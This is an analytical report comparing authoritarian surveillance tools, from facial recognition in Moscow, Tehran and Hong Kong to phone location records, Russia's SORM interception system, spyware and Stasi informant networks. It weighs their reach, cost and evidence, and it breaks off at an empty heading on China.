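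OVD-Info knows of at least 595 cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters, including the 141 preventive detentions. They also used it to find men for the war. The system has spread beyond Moscow and can use footage from street cameras, metro cameras and some portable recorders. The government also planned to add cameras at the border. In spring 2023 it emerged that Kyrgyzstan, where many Russians had gone to avoid the draft, had joined the Russian system, so people on Russia's wanted list could be identified there too.

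It is unclear how well the wider system works. Sania and colleagues include Sfera among the systems still gaining users or territory, but this reported expansion does not show that a camera in a provincial town can identify an activist from Moscow. Most evidence of routine political use still comes from the Moscow metro, where thousands of cameras film people at close range as they pass through gates and ride up escalators.

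### Iran: enforcing a dress code

Iran has used cameras more to enforce its headscarf law, which applies to every woman in the country, than to find activists. Under the penal code, a woman who appears in public without a headscarf can be fined or jailed for up to two months. Many women stopped wearing one after Mahsa Amini died in September 2022 in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her clothing. Her death set off months of protests. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify unveiled women and send them warnings by text message.

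Cars were the easiest targets because a camera, or an officer looking at its pictures, only had to detect a woman's uncovered hair and read the number plate. The police then texted the car's registered owner, who might be her father or husband, and threatened to impound the car if it happened again. By mid-June 2023 they said they had sent almost a million warnings, confiscated about 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. That is about one confiscated car for every 500 warnings. Confiscating a car requires officers, a tow truck and somewhere to put it, while a text costs almost nothing.

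Citizens supply some of the sightings. The UN fact-finding mission set up after Iran's 2022 protests described an app called Nazer in its March 2025 report. Police and approved members of the public use the app to report cars in which they have seen an unveiled woman, entering the plate number, place, date and time. The app alerts the police and sends the car's owner a warning. The authorities later extended it to taxis, buses and ambulances. Nazer works more like an informant network than a camera, but the person reporting doesn't need to know the woman's name.

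The mission also reported that the authorities used drones to watch for unveiled women in Tehran and the south of the country, and that in early 2024 they installed facial recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran to check on female students. The software at the university is among the clearest evidence of facial recognition in this campaign, but a university gate is an easy place to use it, since students pass close to the camera and the university already has their photographs. Iranian officials had said in 2022 that they planned to identify women by comparing faces with the national identity database. The million text messages don't prove that they succeeded, because the authorities could have sent them using only license plates and the vehicle register.

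Many women ignored the warnings, and unveiled women were still a common sight in Tehran and other large cities through 2025, after more than two years of enforcement by camera. Parliament passed a stricter law that would have required the police to build identification systems with fixed and mobile cameras, but the authorities put it on hold in December 2024, after President Masoud Pezeshkian publicly questioned it. The leadership was probably more worried about another wave of protests than about women going unveiled.

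The cameras evidently did not make up for that. The police could use them to identify cars carrying unveiled women, but had neither the staff nor, it seems, the political backing to punish so many. Although the system failed to restore obedience, some women still lost their cars, university places or jobs because of it.

These findings all predate the unrest that began in the last days of 2025 and the war of 2026, so they can't show how the police used cameras in either, or whether women continued to defy the dress rules openly through both. A network built to enforce headscarf rules could also help the police find protesters. But an arrest after a demonstration doesn't show that a camera was involved unless there is a court file or an officer's statement like those from Moscow.

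### Hong Kong: a system built for more than crime

During Hong Kong's 2019 protests, demonstrators pulled down "smart" lampposts because they suspected the posts had facial recognition, which the government denied. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page now lists smart lampposts among the places where the force mounts cameras. It also lists "Safeguarding National Security" first among the network's four purposes, ahead of preventing and detecting crime.

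Press reports differ on the size of the network because some count only the police's own cameras. By the end of 2025 the police had installed about 5,000 and connected another 6,000 belonging to other departments and organisations, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council paper. They plan to reach about 60,000 by 2028 and add 6,500 more by 2031. Joe Chow, the police chief, told an interviewer "the more cameras, the better", according to The Standard, and confirmed that he was aiming for the camera density of mainland cities.

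The same paper suggests that surveillance is still expensive with AI. It puts the cost of the expansion at about HK$5.7 billion (roughly US$730 million) up to 2036–37, including staff. The police value the time officers would save searching through footage at HK$19.7 million a year. Over the whole period these savings come to about 3 percent of the cost, and no posts would disappear. Watching 60,000 cameras by hand would cost far more, so the software does make a network of this size practical. The police also proposed to choose their supplier directly, citing geopolitical and supply risks, so there would be no open tender from which outsiders could learn what the police were ordering.

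### What the police can search for

Hong Kong police said at a briefing on 5 November that they would use facial recognition to search recordings from chosen cameras and times and to raise live alerts, according to the anoni.net community's *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports. The digest also describes a successful trial in October, in which police entered the photograph of a missing care home resident in their eighties and found the person within an hour and a half after the disappearance was reported.

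A supervisor ranked inspector or above must approve each search. The police said they lack the computing power to run facial recognition on every camera at once, though they can run it on particular cameras around the clock. Feeds from shopping centres are also to join the network, and the police can search those for faces. The centres' owners will decide whether to put up signs about the link.

The police credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases and make 2,831 arrests by 31 October. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026) gives similar figures, alongside Chow's promise that the new functions would be a guarantee for law-abiding citizens. But nearly all of those arrests came before the police had facial recognition. The figures therefore mostly reflect the use of ordinary cameras, number-plate reading and officers watching footage,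 and they don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved without SmartView.

The police keep facial recognition data for at most 180 days, according to a police statement that Zhao reported. They can use this data to establish when and where someone appeared even after deleting the video, according to press reports in the anoni.net digest. The limit is hard to interpret without knowing whose data the system keeps. The power is fairly narrow if the system keeps data only on people officers have already searched for. But if it keeps templates of everyone who passes a selected camera, the police could enter a new name in May and find out where that person was in December.

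The police said that keeping the data for longer helps them investigate crimes that come to light six months or a year later. This seems to favour the broader reading, because data on people they were already looking for would not help much with a suspect they had never heard of. The limited computing power suggests the narrower reading, at least for most cameras. The police could settle the question by publishing what the system stores about a passer-by who matches nobody.

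### Safeguards without an outside check

Hong Kong has no law specifically on police use of facial recognition. The police rely on their general powers and on the city's privacy law, which exempts data used to prevent or detect crime from some of its rules. They have paid outside consultants to assess the system's effect on privacy, but the force's own guidelines govern how it is supervised.

Eric Lai, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, told AFP in October 2025 that independent watchdogs did not oversee the police effectively and that Hong Kong had no clear rules on police use of AI. He doubted that the existing framework could prevent abuse. According to the AFP report in the Jamaica Observer (2025), the city's privacy regulator would not say whether the government had consulted it on the expansion. An officer later said that the regulator saw "absolutely no problem" with connecting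 the shopping centres. The regulator is more cautious in its own guidance, where it says that people do not normally expect cameras to identify and follow them, and that anyone who uses cameras this way needs a strong justification.

Human review is a safeguard against mistaken identity. It does much less against political use, because an inspector can approve a search for a peaceful critic as easily as one for a burglar, and the match may be correct. The definition of a crime therefore matters more than the error rate. By June 2026, the authorities had arrested 401 people for activities that endanger national security and convicted 182, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Some of those convicted had only posted peaceful comments online.

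That June the government also gave the city's leader the power to treat any criminal act as a national security case, in which the accused can lose the right to bail. Police could therefore run a search for an ordinary criminal investigation and end up using it in a political one without breaking any of the rules on facial recognition. Raymond Siu, Chow's predecessor, had declined to rule out using information from the cameras in national security cases, according to the South China Morning Post.

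There appears to be no public case so far in which Hong Kong police used SmartView's facial recognition against an opponent. This is weak reassurance, because the function has been running for less than three weeks and, as Human Rights Watch notes, the police increasingly make national security arrests without announcing them. The police's own list of aims includes a political purpose, but political use is still an inference from those aims and from how the authorities have used their other powers.

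### Three uses, and what each one takes

Police in Hong Kong, Russia and Iran have used cameras against people in three ways, and the evidence that facial recognition was involved is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

| Use | Clearest case | Human work it needed | Evidence of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people after a protest | Glukhin, Moscow, 2019 | Finding the pictures online, tracing him, bringing the case | A court accepted it, without any police record |
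| Stopping known activists beforehand | Moscow metro, 2022 | Compiling the list, waiting at stations, holding people for hours | Officers told many detainees; not shown for every arrest |
| Enforcing everyday rules | Headscarves in Iran, from 2023 | Reporting cars, impounding them, running court cases | Reported at a university gate; only inferred on the roads |

Identifying people afterwards requires the least capable technology, because investigators can take their time and may find a protester they missed on one recording in another. But it requires the broadest collection of faces, since the person may never have been in trouble before. Hong Kong's search of past footage is well suited to identifying people this way. The city's residents have identity cards with photographs, although the police have not said whether they can search those photographs.

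Preventive detention works with a much shorter list. The police already know whom they want, so they can gather good photographs in advance and put the cameras where those people have to pass. They need a live system and officers close by, but only for a few days a year. Hong Kong's real-time alerts could be used for this too. The software that finds a missing pensioner would work the same way if the police gave it an activist's photograph on the morning of a banned vigil.

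Everyday enforcement is the most ambitious use and the hardest to sustain. Anyone may break the rule, so the police have no list of suspects to work from, and they have to punish enough people to make the threat believable. Schneier and Penney imagine software that fines people immediately, and Iran's text messages come closer to that than anything in Moscow or Hong Kong. But the automatic warnings became easy to ignore because so few led to anything worse. A government with more officers, or one that could take fines straight from bank accounts, might have more success.

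Russia may look like the worst offender partly because outsiders know the most about its surveillance. OVD-Info had a hotline that detainees could call, lawyers obtained case files, and police officers told people why they had stopped them. Hong Kong once had many more journalists and campaigners who could have done similar work, but the authorities have since closed down or driven out many of their organisations. If Hong Kong's police begin to use facial recognition against activists, the public may first learn of it from a defendant who can't understand how the police found him.

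## Whether phones, internet records or other technologies watch as many people

Governments can follow more people through their phones than through street cameras, for more of the day and at a much lower cost. Internet records cover almost as many people as phone records do. Cameras are better at showing what someone did in a public place, and they can recognize people by their faces even when they leave their phones at home. Most other tools either cover fewer people or record each person only occasionally.

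### Six measures of scale

A government with a camera on every corner and one that logs every phone can both claim to watch everyone, but they don't learn the same things. Six measures make the tools easier to compare:

- the share of the population that appears in the records
- the share of the day that the records cover
- whether each record carries a name
- what it reveals about the person
- the cost per person
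- how easily someone can avoid it

In a city, street cameras do well on the first measure, since nearly everyone goes out sometimes, but much worse on the second. Suppose a commuter passes 40 cameras a day and spends ten seconds in view of each. The cameras then film her for less than seven minutes, and some record only the back of her head. The software identifies her only if it matches her face to a stored photograph.

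Hong Kong gives a rough idea of the cost. Its SmartView expansion, at HK$5.7 billion up to 2036–37, works out at nearly US$100 for each of the city's 7.5 million residents. Mainland cities probably pay less for equipment and staff.

### Phone location records

A mobile network locates phones with varying precision. While a phone is idle, the network can place it only within a group of neighbouring cells. The network identifies the particular cell when the phone makes a call, sends a text or exchanges data, and a smartphone exchanges data all day as its apps check for messages. A cell may be a few hundred metres across in a city and several kilometres across in the countryside.

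Phones reach most of the world's population. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the latest estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Some 84 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, and 97 percent of the population lives within range of a 3G or better network. Ownership ranges from 57 percent in low-income countries to over 95 percent in high-income ones. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) had already put ownership above 90 percent in upper-middle-income countries, which then included China. The same figures show that 87 percent of men own a phone, compared with 78 percent of women. Phone records therefore miss more women than men, while cameras do so only where women go out less.

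Compulsory SIM registration links a phone to a named person. A SIM is the card, or increasingly the built-in chip, that identifies a subscriber to the network. About 160 governments require customers to identify themselves when they buy a prepaid SIM, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Democracies also have such laws. Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) found them in 19 of 28 European countries, although Britain and the United States have decided against them.

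Some governments require more than an identity document to register a SIM card. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* lists 14 countries, including China, that required biometrics such as fingerprints by 2021. Buyers in China must pass a facial recognition check, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*

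Some people can still avoid phone tracking where SIM registration is required. GSMA warns that registration can create an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards. People can also leave their phones at home for an evening, though few could go a month without one. Meduza's *Russia says it's fighting scammers* reported that Russia is trying to close some of these gaps. In October 2026 its digital ministry proposed tying built-in SIMs to specific devices and making operators keep their data for longer.

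### How few points single out one person

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) tested how anonymous people remain when a phone operator removes names from its records. They used 15 months of data on 1.5 million people, with locations recorded only by hour and nearest antenna. They picked a few random points from one person's trace, such as near the station at eight on Monday and near the hospital at three on Thursday, and checked whether anyone else had been at all the same places in the same hours. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

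The researchers also made the data coarser by merging antennas and lengthening the time intervals. The share of people they could single out fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would still single out about four-fifths as many people.

Four points can single out a person in phone records, but someone has to supply those points before the person can be named. A government that registers SIMs already has most people's names and doesn't need this method for them. The method is more useful for finding an activist's unregistered phone, using points from camera sightings or card payments.

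Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising data, raised the main challenge, arguing that the high percentages were a product of small datasets. He estimated that four points would single out only 1 percent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) replied in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records on a million people. Four points singled out 98 percent of them. Using a statistical model based on the same data, the researchers estimated that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a country of 60 million.

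They also found a flaw in El Emam's method, which assumes that every person is either unique or has exactly one double. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86 percent. His method predicted that the share would fall to 30 percent in the full million, but it fell only to about 70 percent.

The 93 percent figure is a model's estimate, and de Montjoye was defending his own earlier finding. The minimum the team could prove for 60 million people was 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five. The proof assumes that people move independently of one another, which is not quite true of married couples, for example. When the team varied the model's assumptions for 20 million people, the lowest result with four points was 43 percent.

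The 2013 finding has held up well in other datasets, though the exact percentage varies. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) found that results depend heavily on whose movements are recorded. People who go home and to work every day leave more distinctive traces than taxis, which go all over a city. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) used records of 100,000 people in Japan, where one point singled out about 13 percent and two points 97 percent. Publishing only the number of phones at each antenna does not solve the problem either, because people repeat their routines so closely that *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) reconstructed individual traces from such totals.

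### Internet traffic and messages

About 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet, according to ITU (2026). Russia's security services can monitor most of the country's traffic through SORM, a system they began building in the early 1990s. Phone and internet companies must install equipment that copies the traffic on their networks and connects to control panels at the FSB, the main domestic security service.

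Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) explains that Russian officers can use SORM, the state's interception system, to search phone and internet data without the telecom company's knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights objected in 2015 that no logs of these searches were available, which made abuse almost impossible to investigate. Glukhin faced the same lack of records with facial recognition in Moscow. Recorded Future found that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua have bought surveillance equipment from SORM suppliers.

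The best recent evidence on SORM comes from Ivan Kirsanov, a programmer for one of those suppliers, who left Russia in 2025 with an archive of internal documents. Meduza's *He helped build the surveillance system the FSB uses* (2026) describes how he gave the documents to iStories, an investigative news outlet. Nasha Niva's *How the system used by the FSB to monitor Russians online works* summarises what iStories found in the files, which date from 2021 to 2024.

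SORM equipment is designed to link all traffic to a subscriber, using the phone number on a mobile network or the login on a home connection. If a guest opens a banned site over home Wi-Fi, SORM attributes the visit to whoever signed the internet contract. A database called Yanvar ("January") stores the results for six months to three years. The FSB can listen to ordinary calls and read ordinary texts. It cannot read most internet content, because websites and messaging apps now encrypt it and SORM's developers did not try to break the encryption.

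The Moscow Times' Russian service reports that the remaining metadata in SORM can show that someone visited Google, YouTube or the site of Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, but not what they searched for or read. SORM also records when calls on Telegram and WhatsApp begin and end, so the FSB could work out who had spoken to whom by looking for two people whose calls started and stopped at the same moments. The documents don't show whether the FSB does this.

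Some apps reveal more than others. Signal's traffic usually looks like any other encrypted connection. Telegram puts an unencrypted identifier at the start of every message, which can single out a user, according to Meduza's *Chats and punishment* (2025). Badly protected traffic can also contain a phone's exact location. Security Affairs reported that in 2018 the researcher Leonid Evdokimov found SORM devices that anyone could open over the internet, some of which held GPS coordinates from people's phones.

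Encryption also doesn't protect the records a company keeps about its own customers. Russian operators already give the FSB passport details, tax numbers, bank accounts and locations, according to Meduza's *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore*. Other organisations with their own networks, which may include banks and universities, must keep three years of records of what users do on their systems. Since April 2026 the FSB has also been able to demand a free copy of almost any organisation's database, which may prove more useful than intercepting communications.

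The companies pay for SORM. Under a plan reported by the technology site CNews (2026), new internet providers would have to buy the equipment before they could get a licence and start earning money. There seems to be no public figure for the cost per person.

China's government can access private messages more easily than Russia's because the dominant messaging app, WeChat, does not encrypt them end to end. The company can read messages on its servers and hand them over. Switching from texting to WeChat therefore does not hide what people write from the state, as switching to WhatsApp does from SORM in Russia.

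Network equipment can cover what the platforms miss. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells other governments a version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. heise online's *China's Geedge Networks supplies censorship systems to countries* reports that every packet of data passes through the company's gateway, which can handle a whole country's traffic. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, analysed leaked code and found that it matches internet sessions to subscribers' phone numbers. Myanmar's military government has bought the system and can use it to locate phone subscribers in real time. The country has about 33 million internet users.

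### Payments, plates, drones, DNA and Wi-Fi

Card and app payments record only a few moments of the day, but they come with the account holder's name. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people. The place and time of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them, and knowing the prices made people even easier to single out.

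Russia is extending its interception system, SORM, to payments. Banks have to install it by 2027, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Meduza's *Russia’s FSB gets round-the-clock access to crypto exchange customer data* (2026) reports that the FSB will have constant access to cryptocurrency exchanges' customer data from March 2027, although the industry had asked to provide it only on request. Where shops still accept cash, people can use it to avoid this monitoring. A state digital identity creates a named record of each website login, much as a card does for each purchase in a shop. China launched one for internet services in 2025 and described it as voluntary.

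Number-plate readers cover only people who travel by road, and they miss passengers. China has roughly one car for every four people. But the readers are cheap for what they cover, because one reader on a busy road can log tens of thousands of cars a day.

Drones carry cameras, so they have the same problems with angle and light as a camera on a pole. A small drone can follow a crowd for perhaps half an hour before its battery runs out. Commercial satellite images show far less detail. Even in the sharpest, a pixel is about 30 centimetres wide, so a person seen from above fills only two or three. In 2020, a company flew camera planes over Baltimore that could film most of the city by day, but each person was roughly one pixel, and the police needed cameras on the ground to identify people.

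Fixed towers can watch more continuously. Anna (2026), in the surveillance newsletter *The global net*, describes at least 350 towers near the US-Mexico border, with over a million people living within their view. The software detects people and vehicles and can follow them from one tower to the next. The US government plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 more towers, or about $670,000 each. They may be worth that price in a desert, but in a city buildings would block most of their view.

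DNA identifies people more reliably than a face does, but it doesn't track them. It places someone at a scene only if they left blood, saliva or skin there and an officer collected it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that officials in Xinjiang were taking samples from residents aged 12 to 65. Police in the rest of China need far fewer samples. A son inherits his father's Y chromosome almost unchanged, so a sample from one man can lead the police to his male relatives. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2020 that police had set out to sample 35 to 70 million men, or 5 to 10 percent of the male population.

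Wi-Fi sensing is the least developed of these tools. A body disturbs the radio waves between a router and the devices around it, and software can learn the pattern a particular person makes while walking. The method works in the dark and on people who wear masks or carry no phone. But it can identify only people whose patterns it has already recorded, and moving the furniture may cause errors. There appears to be no public evidence that any government uses it on a large population.

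### Spyware reads everything on a few phones

Spyware reveals more than any other technology discussed here. Once on a phone, it can read messages before the app encrypts them, copy photographs and switch on the microphone. Privacy International lists cases of its use from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, as well as Poland, Greece and Mexico.

Phone spyware costs too much to use for mass surveillance. According to a price list that The New York Times reported in 2016, spying on ten phones cost $650,000, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. At $65,000 each, spying on ten million phones would cost $650 billion. Wide use would also make someone more likely to discover the software flaw that the spyware exploits, which Apple or Google would then fix.

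Copying a phone's contents by hand is limited in a different way, because an officer needs to have the phone. Digital security researchers examined the phone of a rights activist who had unlocked it for officers at the Russian border. They found that officers can secretly copy contacts and call history from an Android phone without a cable or special app, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported in September 2026.

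A government can also locate a chosen phone from a distance. Phone networks exchange signalling messages so that customers can use their phones abroad, and an outsider with access to this system can ask where a phone is. *Finding You* (2023), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, explains how this works. The group later uncovered two covert operations of this kind and warned in *Bad Connection* that they can go unnoticed for years. The method suits a search for a few people, such as exiles living where their own government has no cameras.

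### How much there is to store

Video takes up far more space than phone records. A camera that sends 3 megabits a second produces about 32 gigabytes a day (3 million bits ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds). If a phone network recorded each customer's location 300 times a day, or about every five minutes, at 100 bytes per record, it would produce 30 kilobytes a day per person. For ten million people, that would be 300 gigabytes a day, about as much as nine cameras produce. The 100 bytes is a generous estimate, since a record needs little more than a subscriber number, a time and an antenna number.

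The gap narrows sharply if the police keep face templates instead of video. A template of 512 numbers at four bytes each takes up about 2 kilobytes. The table assumes a city of ten million people with 50,000 cameras, which capture each person's face clearly enough to make a template 50 times a day.

| What the police keep | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video from 50,000 cameras | 1,620 terabytes | 48,600 terabytes |
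| Face templates, 50 per person | 1 terabyte | 30 terabytes |
| Phone locations, 300 per person | 0.3 terabytes | 9 terabytes |
| Named camera sightings, 50 per person | 0.05 terabytes | 1.5 terabytes |

Raw video takes up 5,400 times as much space as the phone records, but face templates take up only about three times as much. If the software identifies each face immediately, the police can discard the template and keep a 100-byte line with the name, time and place, which makes the camera records smaller than the phone records.

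Discarding the pictures would make it impossible to check a doubtful match later. Keeping a small image of each face, at perhaps 20 kilobytes, would add 10 terabytes a day, which is still less than 1 percent of the raw video.

Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to think that cameras can't match phones. The cameras, their connections and the processors that analyse the pictures cost more. Hong Kong's police still can't run facial recognition on every camera at once. A phone company already owns its antennas, which its customers have paid for. Even at $50 a terabyte, the disks for a year of the phone records in the table would cost about $5,500, or a small fraction of a cent per person.

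### People who leave their phones at home

Cameras still record a protester who leaves her phone at home, even though her movements won't appear in phone records. This is the best reason to think that cameras give governments something phones cannot.

Phone records are also too coarse to show who took part in a protest. If 500 people demonstrate in a square where one cell serves 20,000 phones, at most 2.5 percent of those phones belong to protesters. The police could exclude phones that are there every day, which probably belong to residents and office workers, and look for those that moved along the route of the march. The remaining phones would still include those of shoppers, journalists and people who stopped to watch. Camera footage can help the police tell protesters from bystanders by showing, for example, who carried a banner.

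But a missing phone can attract attention too. In Xinjiang, the police platform sent officers to ask about phones that had gone "off-grid". Elsewhere, the police could look for phones that normally cross the city on Saturdays but stayed at home on the day of the march. Many of their owners would have been ill or tired, so this works better for checking existing suspects than for finding new ones.

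The picture that identifies a protester may also come from somebody else's phone. Anna describes how French police looked for footage of looting on TikTok and Instagram in October 2026. They worked out where it was filmed, then followed the looters on street cameras, sometimes to their homes. Neither source would have been enough on its own. Moscow police similarly began with pictures on Telegram when they searched for Glukhin.

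People can leave their phones at home for an afternoon, but few can live without one, especially in Chinese cities, where people use them to pay for nearly everything. Police can therefore learn most people's ordinary movements from their phones, and cameras add little. Cameras add the most on days when people are trying to hide, and an authoritarian government may care more about those few days than about ordinary ones.

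### Whether AI is the technology that scales

If AI is what makes both cameras and phones useful for surveillance, comparing the two could distract from its role. Software can now recognise faces, transcribe speech and summarise messages, so a government might use it to search everything it collects.

The argument is strong for phone calls. If ten million people each spend ten minutes a day on ordinary calls, they produce about 1.7 million hours of audio. Listening to all of it would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A processor that transcribes 100 hours of speech in an hour, running all day, could replace about 300 of them, so roughly 700 processors would be enough. A language model could then pick out the conversations that mention a strike or a march, even if the speakers avoided the words on a keyword list.

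Building such a system has been harder than one would expect from the arithmetic, at least in Russia. IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) investigated Pauk ("Spider"), an AI project that the FSB gave to a company in Kazan. Officers would have used it to search monitored media and restricted databases for people and events. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that the contractor never delivered a working system. One failed contract doesn't show that the FSB will fail again, and commercial language models have improved a great deal since the project began.

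AI also can't read messages that the FSB can't decrypt. The leaked SORM documents describe a keyword search, but a source told iStories that officers rarely used it, because it needed a lot of computing power and there was little unencrypted text to search. Better software would help only with the computing power. To deal with encryption, the government has banned voice and video calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, which will push some people back to ordinary calls that SORM can record in full.

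AI matters much less for location records. Finding every phone that was in a square at noon is a simple database search, which governments could do long before facial recognition worked well. AI was necessary to search video, speech and free text on a large scale. It therefore explains how cameras became comparable to phones, but not why the phone network reaches so many people.

### Where cameras lead, tie and trail

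Entries below without a named source are judgments based on how each tool works. They describe what a government can collect, because there is hardly any evidence of how often officers look at the data.

| Tool | People covered | Share of the day | Name attached | What it reveals | Cost per person | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Most people who go out in a well-covered city | Minutes | After a face match | Exact place, companions, actions | Nearly US$100 up to 2036–37, from Hong Kong's figures | Hide the face or take another route |
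| Phone location | 84% of people aged 10 and over, per 王 | Nearly all of it | Yes, where registration works; some 160 governments require it, per GSMA | Area, routine, home and workplace | Under a cent a year for storage | Leave the phone behind |
| Internet interception | 76% of the world is online, per ITU | Whenever a device is connected | The subscriber, per Nasha Niva | Sites, apps and call times; little encrypted content | Unknown; companies pay in Russia | Use a VPN or someone else's connection |
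| Payments | People who use cards or apps | A few moments | Yes | Place, time and price, per de Montjoye and colleagues | Low, since banks keep records anyway | Pay cash |
| Plate readers | People who travel by road | Moments on main roads | The owner, not the driver | Route | Low on busy roads | Take a bus or borrow a car |
| Drones and satellites | Whoever is below | Minutes to hours | Rarely | Crowd size, movement | High | Go indoors |
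| DNA | 35 to 70 million men in China, by the 2020 estimate | None | Yes | Family ties, traces at a scene | One sample each | Very hard, since a relative's sample may be enough |
| Wi-Fi sensing | People in equipped rooms | While in the room | Only if recorded before | Presence, movement | Unknown | Hard to notice |
| Spyware | Chosen targets | Nearly all of it | Yes | Almost everything on the phone | About $65,000, from the 2016 price list | Use another phone |

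Cameras score lower than phones on four of the six measures. They cover fewer people, because phones work in villages and on country roads where nobody has installed a camera. This difference is probably small in the centre of Moscow or Shanghai. The difference in how much of a person's day they cover is much larger, because even 40 cameras on a commute film a person for only a few minutes.

Cameras are also worse than phones for identifying people by name, but this depends on the country. A government with weak SIM registration and a complete collection of identity photographs might find it easier to match a name to a face than to a phone. The cost gap is smallest where a city already owns its cameras and adds only new software, as some Chinese authorities now do.

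Phone networks and cameras reveal about the same amount. A phone network records whom people call and where they sleep, while a camera shows who walked beside them and what they were carrying. Spyware reveals more than either, and an informant may hear things that neither can record.

Cameras are the hardest of these technologies to avoid, at least where there are enough of them. A person can switch off a phone in a second, but hiding from every camera on the way to a protest means covering their face for the whole journey. In many places, a police officer would notice the covered face before any software detected it.

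## Whether informants and paper files reached the same scale

Informants can cover a whole society, but they collect different information from cameras. East Germany's Stasi had roughly one informant for every 85 people in its last years, and Minxin Pei's estimates give China about the same proportion today. Informants can report a plan before anyone acts on it, but no network of them has recorded where ordinary people went each day, because someone would have had to follow them all and write it down.

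### How many people worked for the Stasi

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its records. East Germany had about 16 million people, so there was one full-time Stasi employee for every 176 people. Officers chose informers because of the friends and colleagues they already had, and generally turned volunteers away. Some informers believed in socialism, and others wanted help with their careers. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and met their officer in secret.

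Historians disagree about the number of informers. *Citizen Spies* (DW, 2008) reported Helmut Müller-Enbergs's new count of 189,000, which replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. Five years later another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, put the number at 109,000. The dispute reached parliament, where a question to the government (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013) suggested that the agency had misinformed members.

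Kowalczuk doubted that the total should include everyone registered for lending the Stasi a flat for secret meetings, since officers had often rented the flat themselves. He had similar doubts about "societal collaborators", loyal citizens who often dealt with the Stasi much as any official would.

The BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) tested both objections. Of 502 usable files on secret flats and similar arrangements, only 51 percent involved a civilian who had agreed to help. The true share may have been higher, because Stasi officers could easily have destroyed the files of real helpers first in 1989. In the district of Nordhausen, researchers read the files of all 144 societal collaborators. Thirteen files contained no reports, while 51 people had reported only on their work and 43 had also reported on people they knew outside it.

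The agency kept both groups in its total of 189,000, but conceded that this figure counts files, not active spies. Officers had left many files on supposedly active informers untouched for long periods, so the number who reported regularly was well below the total, though nobody can say by how much.

If informers had been spread evenly, someone who knew 150 East Germans would have had a 64 percent chance of knowing at least one, even on Kowalczuk's lower figure. On the agency's figure, the chance would have been 83 percent. Most of the informers people knew would never have reported on them.

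### What the files held

Stasi files contained informers' reports and what officers learned by opening mail, tapping telephones and secretly searching homes. Staff used card indexes to find files. For example, one index listed the Stasi's secret flats by street, and another listed cases.

A clerk who knew a person's name could probably find the right card quickly. But a card index helps only with searches that match how it is sorted. To learn who had visited a certain church on a certain Saturday, an officer would have had to guess which files might mention such a visit and read them. An officer with stored camera sightings can answer the same question with one search.

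The archive now takes up to six months to tell applicants whether they appear in the indexes, and up to two years to show them the records. These waits are a poor guide to how quickly the Stasi could retrieve records, because the archive has a backlog of requests and has to black out other people's details.

Faster searches would not always have helped the Stasi. In September 1989 an informer code-named "Paule" warned it about the founding meeting of New Forum, an opposition movement. Officers watched the meeting of about 25 activists and let it go ahead. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, they had no idea how much momentum the group would gain. The Berlin Wall fell two months later. The officers already knew who had met and where, so face recognition would have told them little more.

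### The lasting cost to trust

The damage informers did to trust outlasted the Stasi. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared East German counties with different densities of informers. Each Stasi district office set its own strategy, so the density could change abruptly at a district border, although people on either side lived under the same national laws and often had much the same history. Because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people were already suspicious or discontented, the economists used only the part of the difference in density that came from district-wide strategy.

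An increase of 0.14 percentage points in informer density, or about one extra informer for every 700 people, lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008. It also lowered monthly income by €84. The effect on trust was small for any one person, but it had lasted nearly two decades. Lichter and colleagues reported the same pattern when they published the study in an economics journal in 2021.

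The comparison can't fully separate the effect of informers from the effect of everything else a zealous district office did, such as making more arrests. Lichter and colleagues accept that their measure captures the effect of the Stasi as a whole. Their study is still the best evidence that this style of policing harms people, and that the harm continues under a different government.

### Pei's count for China

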